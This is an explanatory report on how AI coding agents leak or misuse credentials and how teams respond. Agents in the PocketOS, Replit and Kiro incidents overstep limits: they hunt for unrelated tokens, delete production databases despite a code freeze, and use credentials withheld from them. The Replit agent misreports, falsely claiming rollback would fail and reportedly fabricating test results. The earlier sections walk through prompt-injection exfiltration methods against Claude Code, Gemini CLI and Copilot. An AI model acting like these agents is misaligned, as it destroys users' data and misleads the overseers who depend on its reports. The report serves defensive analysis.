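- **Commits and pull requests.** These publish whatever files the agent puts in them. In the attack on Copilot, the secrets left in a Git commit, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.
- **Images and links.** If the agent's answer includes an image from another site, the program that displays the answer may fetch it automatically and send the address, with any data in it, to that site. A link does the same when the user clicks it.

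An agent without any of these channels couldn't look anything up or deliver its work, so developers usually restrict channels to destinations they trust. These approvals are often too broad. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages was pre-approved to access huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models and data. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including repositories that an attacker could create. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*, an attacker who planted text in a session could make the tool request files from those repositories and so obtain the contents of files or environment variables. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

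An agent that cannot compose its own web addresses can still leak data through the links it chooses to follow. Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Anthropic's web tool could open only certain addresses, including links on pages it had already fetched. Researchers built a site with many links, and the order in which the agent followed them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed this channel by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also prevented legitimate browsing from one page to the next.

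### One tool without the secrets, another with them

In June 2026 Microsoft published details of a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action. The flaw shows how all three conditions can be met even in a system whose designers had anticipated the danger. The Action runs Claude Code on a pipeline machine, for instance to review pull requests. The harness needs an Anthropic API key to call the model, so the key is in the harness's environment.

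Anthropic had foreseen that an attacker might get the agent to run a command that prints this environment. For workflows that outsiders could trigger, the harness therefore removed secrets from the environment of any command it ran through its Bash tool, so a command that printed its own environment would not have shown the key. The harness could also confine these commands to a sandbox.

The harness ran the Read tool, which opens files, inside its own process rather than in a separate program, and the key was still present there. When the model requested the Linux file that shows a program's starting environment, the harness put the key into the model's context. Microsoft's researchers triggered this with the kind of text a stranger could put in an issue or a comment.

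The model is likely to refuse to disclose a credential, and GitHub automatically redacts known types of key, but both of these further safeguards failed in the test. The key could then leave through a web request, a comment on the issue, or the log if the project had turned on full output. Which routes were available depended on how the project had set up its workflow. An attacker can check this in advance because a public project's workflow file is also public.

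Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.128 on 5 May. The fix blocks the Read tool from opening several sensitive system files, including the one that contains the process's environment variables. This closes the route Microsoft found, but the key remains in the harness's process, so any other tool that runs inside that process needs its own block. Microsoft's analysis implies that running the Read tool in the same stripped environment as Bash would have fixed the underlying cause.

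Microsoft carried out the theft in its own test workflow and describes no victims. It obtained the key for the model, although other credentials on the machine might have been readable in the same way. The flaw was not easy to find. The researchers first had an AI model probe the system from outside, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They succeeded only after giving it the code and directing its work. A maintainer who read that the Action removes secrets from its commands would have had little reason to suspect the file reader.

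### Patches that move the gap

The vendors' responses to Comment and Control were similarly narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical and, according to SecurityWeek, blocked only the command-line program the researchers had used. The review agent kept its other tools. Google added warnings to the model's instructions and left the tools unchanged. GitHub called the issue a known architectural limitation. The three companies paid bounties of $100, $1,337 and $500, respectively. Guan did not try to defeat Anthropic's fix completely, but thinks the attack would still work with different text.

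Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories, in their default configurations, and retested Anthropic's after each fix. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole but also revealed where the new boundary lay, so he knew where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or using the logs, through a channel that a defender's list of every channel known at the time would have missed.

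In Google's agent, a restriction that the project's operator had configured did not take effect when the agent ran a command. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Google changed how its agent decides whether to trust a folder when no person is present, and warned that the change could break existing pipelines. OpenAI's Codex had a weakness in workflows whose stages share a folder. A file that one stage had written, possibly under an attacker's influence, became trusted input for the next.

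Meged traces all of these to a safety check that the harness runs once and never repeats. A command that only reads a file is safe by itself, and so is a step that publishes the agent's output, but together they publish the file. He wants harnesses to check again when a later step uses the result. This account of the GitHub cases is plausible, but it comes from a researcher whose company sells security testing. The reports also disagree about the extent of the damage. Help Net Security explicitly reports leaked secrets only from Anthropic's pipeline, while *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes secrets stolen from the vendors' repositories in general.

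Closing a single channel still has some value, because an attacker then has to find a new one, which takes skill and time. Willison counts dozens of data-stealing attacks on commercial AI products and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that leaked the data. But a vendor can only close the channels in its own product. When a developer connects a coding agent to a database tool from one company and a messaging tool from another, nobody has tested the combination.

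### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Because no one can yet block prompt injection reliably, Willison advises people to avoid a particular combination of capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal the data.

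An attacker can trick an agent into fetching private data and sending it to them if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison's example is a single GitHub tool that provided all three, since it could read private repositories, read public issues and create pull requests.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

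- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says the agent must not run autonomously and needs supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes of state, such as deleting a database, which can do great harm without any data leaving. It is also more permissive, since it lets an agent have all three properties under supervision, while Willison tells users who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. Both rules address prompt injection, but the table also applies them to leaks with other causes.

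| Leak | Would removing untrusted content have stopped it? | Would removing the readable secret have stopped it? | Would removing outside communication have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on GitHub that published pipeline keys | Yes, but they could no longer review strangers' contributions | Yes | Only if the limit covered comments, logs and commits too |
| Antigravity and the planted guide | Yes, but the agent could no longer read the open web | Yes | Yes, if the limit covered the browser tool |
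| Malicious npm packages | Not by filtering what the model reads | Yes | Only if the limit covered every program on the machine |
| Router that copies secrets | No | Yes | No, because the agent needs that connection to reach its model |
| Plain request to an exposed agent | Only if the developer counts every user as untrusted | Yes | Rarely, because the agent's reply is the channel |
| Assistant that read a whole .env file during a code review | No, because nobody attacked it | Yes | No, because the file went to the model's provider |

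Removing the secret works in every row, almost by definition. Filtering untrusted content would have stopped the injection attacks, but it would also have prevented the work people had set up the agents to do. Limiting communication fails wherever the leak uses a connection the agent needs to function.

The rules also exclude some valuable work. An agent that responds to production failures at night reads error logs, which often contain text that customers typed into a form, so an attacker can plant text for it to read. It also has access to production, and it is useful only if it can restart a service or reverse a faulty update. Because the agent has all three properties, Meta's rule requires a person to approve the repair, even in the middle of the night. Meta concedes that the rule suits background processes of this kind badly.

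The coding agent in Meta's example can change some production systems, so it must not process untrusted input. A filter admits only material from trusted authors, and people review what it has wrongly excluded. This could suit a large company that writes most of its own code. A small team whose project depends on hundreds of outside packages would have to keep the agent from reading those packages' documentation, or withhold production access while it does.

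Splitting the work into separate sessions can get around some of these limits. An agent could research the migration error with web access but no database access, and a new session could then apply the fix with the password but no web access. A memory file, or a shared folder like the one in the Codex workflows, can still defeat this separation by carrying a planted instruction from the first session into the second, so a person has to check whatever passes between them, or a strict format has to restrict it.

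Meta warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a dangerous step without reading it. The rule refers to access to sensitive systems, so it still applies if another program adds the key to the agent's requests and the agent never sees it. With that setup, a thief could no longer copy the credential, but planted text could still make the agent use it.

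## What can a thief do with a stolen secret, and for how long?

A thief who copies an agent's key no longer needs the agent. Most of these keys are bearer tokens, so the copy works from any machine that can reach the service, and it keeps working after the developer fixes the flaw that exposed it. An attacker who only tricks the agent into using its key loses access when the developer stops the session or fixes the flaw.

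A thief can do whatever the stolen key's permissions allow. A key that can read the customer database lets the thief copy the records, or change and delete them if it can also write. Microsoft links an attacker it calls Storm-3168 to agent-driven attacks that deleted resources and collected further credentials in Azure, its cloud service. With a key for a paid service, the thief can run up charges in the owner's name or sell the access. Google found that the average advertised price of a stolen or resold account for AI services more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

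### The usable window

The usable window, W, is the time during which a stolen credential still works for the thief. It starts at the theft and ends when the credential expires or when its owner finishes revoking it, whichever comes first:

W = min(expiry, detection + revocation)

Expiry is the time from the theft until the credential expires. Detection is the time from the theft until the owner notices it, and revocation is the time from then until the credential stops working.

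Suppose a thief copies a database password that expires in 90 days. If the company notices after 20 days and takes one more day to revoke it, the thief can use it for 21 days. If the password had expired after an hour, the thief could have used it for only that hour, even if the company had never noticed. A standing credential may have no expiry at all, and then the thief can use it until somebody notices and revokes it.

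Leaked secrets often stay valid for years because nobody revokes them. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets from public code that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. It reported the result in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Thieves may not have taken all of these secrets, but anyone who copied a still-working one in 2022 could have used it for at least three years.

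Expiry and revocation can both take longer than they seem to in shutting a thief out. When an access token's one-hour lifetime ends, a thief who also has the refresh token can use it to get a new one. Some servers check an access token without asking the service that issued it, so they may go on accepting it until it expires, even after the company has revoked the key behind it.

Harm grows with W up to the limit set by scope, at a speed that depends on the secret. A thief with a key for an AI service adds to the bill every day. A thief with a database password may copy the whole customer table in the first hour, after which three more weeks of access yield only new records. Cutting W from three weeks to one day would therefore prevent most of the loss from the AI key but very little of the loss from the database password, for which narrower scope would help more.

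### Three weeks of free computing

In March 2026 a thief stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR published an unusually detailed account of the incident (METR, 2026).

One of its researchers was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, a machine rented from Amazon, and deliberately put a dashboard for them on the public internet, protected by a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model had written it with little human review, and it had a fail-open flaw. When the login check stopped working, the dashboard gave no warning and let in visitors it should have refused. It stayed open for several days.

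METR suspects that the attacker found the site through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption. Anyone watching these lists can spot new sites whose names suggest language models or agents. The attacker then got an agent on the dashboard to reveal its API key just by asking, and also added a login key to the machine so they could come back.

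Over the next three weeks the attacker used the stolen API key to run publicly available models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* puts the commercial value of the credits used at about $600,000, which averages about $28,600 a day. METR didn't lose that sum, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations normally make many model requests, so a large volume did not look strange. Its staff were used to odd errors about rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may make in a given time), many of them spurious, and the internal usage dashboard did not show everyone the data on rate-limited requests. METR was not paying for the credits, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. It also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

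The theft lasted for weeks, and nearly all of that time passed before METR detected it. Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the source and revoked the researcher's access immediately. The dashboard had been open only for days, so closing it would not have been enough to end the theft.

The damage was limited because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information, and its security consultant, Calif, confirmed its findings after a separate assessment. A spending cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced the damage further, by limiting three weeks of theft to $21,000. But METR's own evaluations might have hit the same cap, so METR would probably have needed separate keys for large and small jobs.

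METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can and begun monitoring them for unusual use. Both changes should help it detect a stolen key sooner. It has also worked to remove false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner and reduced some of their permissions. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet, and METR has tightened its rules about keeping its credentials on machines it doesn't own.

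### A second way in

The login key that the attacker added to METR's machine was an SSH key. SSH is the usual way to log in to a server remotely. The server keeps a list of public keys, and anyone who holds a matching private key can log in. Adding a key to that list gave the attacker a second way in, which worked without the dashboard, the agent or the stolen API key.

If METR had only replaced the API key on the machine, the attacker could have logged in and copied the new one. A key that expired daily would not have prevented this, because the attacker could have returned each day for the current one. METR cut off this access by stopping the whole machine, and it replaced every credential on it, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken.

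In Microsoft's cloud, an application signs in through a service principal, an account that belongs to the application instead of a person. A service principal can have several secrets at once, so a company can move its programs to a new secret without an interruption. An intruder with enough permission can also add a secret, which will still work if the company deletes only the one that leaked.

Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder it calls Storm-2949, who had taken over employees' accounts at a company. The intruder tried to add credentials to a service principal, to keep access even if the company recovered the accounts. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions. Least privilege therefore limits how long an intruder can keep access, as well as what the intruder can do with it.

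Each credential the intruder adds has its own usable window, which starts when the intruder creates it. Any further secret the intruder finds with the first one also has its own window. The intrusion is over only when all of these windows have closed, including any in other companies' systems.

In mid-October 2026, intruders stole the credentials of several applications belonging to ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service copies its customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. Customers had already given these applications broad access, so the intruders could try to sign in as the backup service without any employee's password, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. Clubic's *Le FBI alerte sur l'usage de l'IA dans des attaques* reports that the security company Huntress counted at least 162 compromised business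 accounts, and that in some of them the intruders had changed credentials to try to keep their access. ConnectWise shut the service down, but that could not undo changes the intruders had already made in a customer's account.

Reports differ on how far this attack reached. The FBI says it "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Microsoft, which investigated the attack, gives the same number for attempted sign-ins and adds that most attempts in the wider campaign failed. Huntress's count is a minimum, so the true number of break-ins is probably between that count and the FBI's figure.

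### How quickly thieves use what they find

The intruders in the ConnectWise case used ARTEX, a program for penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the steps, run the tools and decide what to do with the results. Criminals and spies were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

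Some of these operators start by looking for keys that other people have leaked. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which applications use to prove their identity when they sign in. The agents then signed in as those applications. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that they took storage keys, keys for AI services and the contents of Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store secrets.

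In one intrusion, an agent began taking data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Its first batch of requests failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, requests with the same secret and the right version succeeded. No person helped, according to GitGuardian's article in Help Net Security.

The five-minute figure comes from a single case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. GitGuardian treats the case as part of an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agent software in general. The timing matters more to the key's owner than which tool was used. Almost no company could notice a theft, find the person responsible for the key and revoke it within five minutes. A token with an hour left would still have worked, and only one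 that had expired before the search began would have been useless to the thief.

Other published timings are hard to compare with this one because they start from different points. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, the FBI took that figure from Microsoft, so it is not independent evidence. Google describes a case in which attackers using a similar program went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. These are all examples of fast attacks and don't show how long a typical one takes. The FBI was concerned enough about them to begin a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves, as Otto reports in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (2026).

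GitGuardian tested how well an agent finds secrets without a dedicated scanner. It had catalogued about 45 agent-based attack frameworks, counting variants, and only four came with a secrets scanner connected to the agent. Its researchers planted nine credentials in the configuration files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository, then gave access to a version of ARTEX that had no scanner. In some prompts they told it to look for exposed secrets, and in others only to assess the repository's security.

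The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. It also recovered an AWS key that the researchers had removed one commit after adding it. The agent used only Git and an ordinary text-search command.

The model then refused to use the credentials, so the test measured discovery, not theft. The test was also small, and GitGuardian sells products that find secrets. But the result fits the Microsoft case, in which an agent did use what it found. One model's refusal gives a key's owner little protection, because ARTEX works with models from many providers. The FBI reports that attackers mostly choose inexpensive DeepSeek models, which show no observable guardrails when the operator describes the work as penetration testing.

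### Collecting keys in bulk

Thieves can also automate the collection of secrets that nobody has published. Google's threat researchers, who track such activity in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, described one attacker who planned, built and ran a mass credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a system of several agents there using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instruction files.

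The agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed technical problems without the attacker's help. Google says they took thousands of third-party credentials. The agents ran inside the first victim's cloud, so their requests came from that organisation's legitimate network addresses, and blocking known criminal addresses would not have stopped them.

Google separately found an exposed server with a dashboard for sorting stolen secrets and checking them in real time. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Because the dashboard shows which keys still work, a thief can keep those until they find a buyer or a better use. An owner who sees no suspicious activity for a week after a leak therefore can't conclude that nobody copied the key. According to Biometric Update, Google also found that operators of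 such systems have begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools, which hold many agents' keys.

A Google threat researcher told ITPro that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". These attacks are faster than before but mostly use existing methods. Google considers the current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective. Microsoft likewise found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing.

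The results also depend heavily on what the attackers start with. Between 10 and 14 October 2026, an automated campaign tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones. Defenders could at least see those failures. An agent with a leaked key that still works doesn't have to guess, and its login looks like that of the application the key belongs to.

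### What to do after a leak

After a leak, responders usually revoke the credential, look for access the intruder has added, review the logs, replace the credential and find the remaining copies, in that order.

Revocation comes first because it is the only step that stops the thief from using the secret. It is hard because people often don't know which programs use the secret. Suppose the production password from the migration example has leaked, and the nightly backup, the billing service and a former employee's reporting script all use it too. Revoking it stops all of them. The company may not find out about the reporting script until a monthly report fails to arrive, or learn that the backups have stopped until it needs to restore one.

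GitGuardian recommends finding out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage, but the thief can use the key during that search. With METR's key, each hour of delay would have cost about $1,200, while revoking it would at worst have interrupted some experiments, so immediate revocation was clearly right. An unplanned outage is also expensive when customers' payments depend on the key, but the company should still rarely wait, because a thief who can read a payment database may copy it before anyone finishes listing the dependent programs. Where the service allows it, the company can first reduce the key's permissions or restrict it to known network addresses. The address restriction fails if the intruder is already working inside the company's own cloud, as the attacker in Google's case was.

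Investigators also need evidence, so the FBI advises organisations to preserve their login records and technical evidence before revoking access, but without delaying urgent containment, as Soha reports. Organisations can usually do both, because revoking a key normally leaves the logs intact. Wiping a machine destroys what was on it, so METR took complete copies of the rented machine and the researcher's laptop before wiping the laptop. Also to preserve evidence, the FBI told ConnectWise's customers to keep the backup application's logins disabled but not to delete the application at first.

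Administrators should search for access the intruder has added before they replace a stolen key, because an intruder with another way in can steal the new key too. According to Clubic, the FBI tells administrators to check Microsoft's directory for added credentials, new applications, new consents (permissions granted to an application) and changed roles. It also tells them to look up the ConnectWise application by its identifier rather than by its displayed name, which another application could share.

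This search is slow in a company that has no list of its legitimate keys. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar key on a server can't tell whether an intruder added it last week or a colleague added it three years ago for a program that still runs. Removing the key may cause an outage, but an intruder may be able to use it to get back in until it's removed.

Investigators can use the logs to find out what the thief did, provided they start the review at the theft and not at its discovery. The FBI asked ConnectWise's customers to review logs going back to at least 1 October, about two weeks before the known theft, and to include failed logins. If the backup, the billing service and the reporting script share one password, the log lists all three and the thief as the same database user. Investigators then have to look for unusual times, addresses or queries, which is difficult if nobody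 knows what the reporting script normally does.

Some records may not exist. If the window lasted 21 days and the company keeps its logs for 14, it cannot see the thief's first week. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) lists "previously configured" data on requests to Microsoft's interface for its cloud services among the records that organisations should preserve. A company that had not switched on this recording before the attack can't recover the data.

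The company should give each program its own replacement credential. This takes longer than putting one new password everywhere, but the company can then tell the programs apart in its logs and revoke one credential without stopping the others. It must also replace every secret that the stolen one could reach. If the leaked key could read a vault of 200 secrets, the company has to replace all 200, each with its own unknown dependents. It can skip a secret only if reliable logs show that nobody read it.

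Finding the copies can wait until last, because a revoked key is useless wherever it remains, including in forks that the owner doesn't control. The search is still worthwhile because it can reveal how the key leaked, and a file that holds one secret often holds others that still work. GitHub's scanner checks a repository's whole history, its branches and the discussions around the code, as Infobae describes, but it doesn't search laptops, saved agent sessions or company chat. If the service that used to accept the key logs the requests it refuses, those logs can help find the copies the scanner misses, because each attempt to use the old key comes either from a program that nobody remembered to update or from someone who has a stolen copy.

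## Can standing access do harm without a thief?

Yes, an agent with a production key can delete data or stop a service while doing the job its user gave it, with no outsider involved. The usual response to a theft helps little in this case. No login looks strange, because the request comes from the company's own machine with a valid key, and the damage is often complete before anyone thinks of revoking the key.

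Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions by agents. An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but does something the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it treats a shared database as a test copy. The other two causes are prompt injection, which lets an outsider direct how the agent uses its authority, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said it was not seeing misaligned models in practice when it published the post. Overeagerness and honest mistakes need no one but the agent and its user, and both can occur in a single session.

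### One request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *Railway API*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, dates the deletion of the company's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company kept its data on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

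According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage, instead of reporting it. For that it needed an API token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He had not known that it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

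The agent then sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

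Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. His account differs from Crane's on the tokens and the backups.

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower options that already existed, including a token for one project that the customer can restrict to one environment. Crane's token had the widest scope, covering his entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Crane still has a point about operations, because a project token, as Railway describes it, does not limit what its holder can do within the project or environment it covers.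 A token made to manage the production site's domains could presumably also have deleted the production volume.

Railway says it also keeps copies of backups at another site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The loss lasted about three days, and Crane's original post, written before the recovery, makes it look worse than it was. But Crane had not known that the copies existed, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether it could restore anything.

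### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane is the only source for the task he gave the agent, the token's purpose, the file it was in, the agent's rules and the nine-second figure. Railway could see the request that reached its API but not the session on his computer. Crane was also in a dispute with both vendors and had contacted lawyers, which gave him a reason to stress their failures over his own. That doesn't make his account false, and Railway's matches it on the token and the deletion.

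When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The title of Crane's post refers to this reply, which he treats as the agent's own testimony about its failure.

The agent's admission of guilt is weak evidence of why it acted. The model generated that reply from a context that already contained the deletion request, the project's rules and a question from an unhappy user. An admission is a likely continuation of such a text, whatever process produced the earlier command. Any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, though still not proof. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises readers to be skeptical of details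 that come from the chatbot.

One part of the confession that can be checked is imprecise. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands that nobody had requested, and Crane says this matches Cursor's published instructions. But the agent had sent a request to a hosting company, which the quoted rule doesn't mention, and had not run a Git command. The deletion did go against the rule's spirit, but an investigator would learn less from the agent's claim to have broken every principle than from a plain log of which files it opened and which requests it sent.

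### Replit and the false report about recovery

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another agent had given its user a wrong account of the damage it had done. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, which offers browser-based programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" at empty query results.

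The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback would not work in this case. He recovered the data anyway, and said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it. A company that believes such a statement may stop looking for a backup it still has, or start rebuilding by hand and overwrite data it could have restored. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

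The Stack (2025) is sceptical of the incident. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and the "production" system looked like a quickly built personal project. He could also have read in Replit's documentation that a rollback reverses database changes. These are good reasons not to treat the case as a business disaster, but the deletion itself is not disputed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

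This agent's normal working environment already reached the live database, so it didn't have to search for a key. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model, and it apparently left the agent's database access unchanged. Masad's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

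The best-known case at a large company is also the most disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and no second person had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires this.

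Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

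The 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, and it is the only source for the claim that it received no customer inquiries. Both accounts could be true if one minor service in one region was down for half a day, although few people would call that brief.

Amazon and the Financial Times also agree more about the access than their dispute suggests. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that Kiro could use whatever the engineer could. The incident involved problems of both access control and AI autonomy, although Amazon describes it as only the former. The role made the deletion possible, and Kiro, by the newspaper's account, selected deletion as the way to make the change. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but its statements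 don't establish whether someone had turned the prompts off or had approved the deletion, which matters a great deal for judging how much the agent contributed.

The evidence for a wider pattern at Amazon is thinner. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, in which the company said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A separate dispute began in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that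 the cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to hide something embarrassing.

### Models that use keys they find

At least one other agent has searched for tokens much as the PocketOS agent did. According to Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents, the agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Other entries record an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to run migrations against a production database.

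Developers also report such behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, dates from February 2026, two months before the deletion. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's warning of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video commentary by Papirus, retells two of the cases. In one, the model needed to open a pull request but was not logged in, so it used a colleague's misplaced GitHub token. In the other, it found a token for the company's chat system and used it to get information it had no tool to retrieve.

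Earlier versions of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, went further during development. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in a comment on Hacker News' *System Card*, they searched for credentials in the operating system's records of running programs. In several cases they gained access to credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, including some for messaging and source control. The Opus 4.6 cases involved tokens that people had left lying around, which a company can fix by removing them. That would not have been enough against a model that also looks inside running programs, because some programs need a key present to work.

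All of these reports come from Anthropic, so they can't show whether its models do this more or less than other companies' models. A log of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the sessions in which the agent stopped and asked. Anthropic has collected only 52 examples of real overeager actions. It says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it.

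Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives rates of harm, though not for found credentials in particular. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database. When an automatic classifier approved actions, the share was 2.4%. Because these sessions had been flagged as suspicious, the share among all sessions must be far lower, unless the flagging was close to random. The figures do show that agents in ordinary use cause harm at this level without anyone attacking them.

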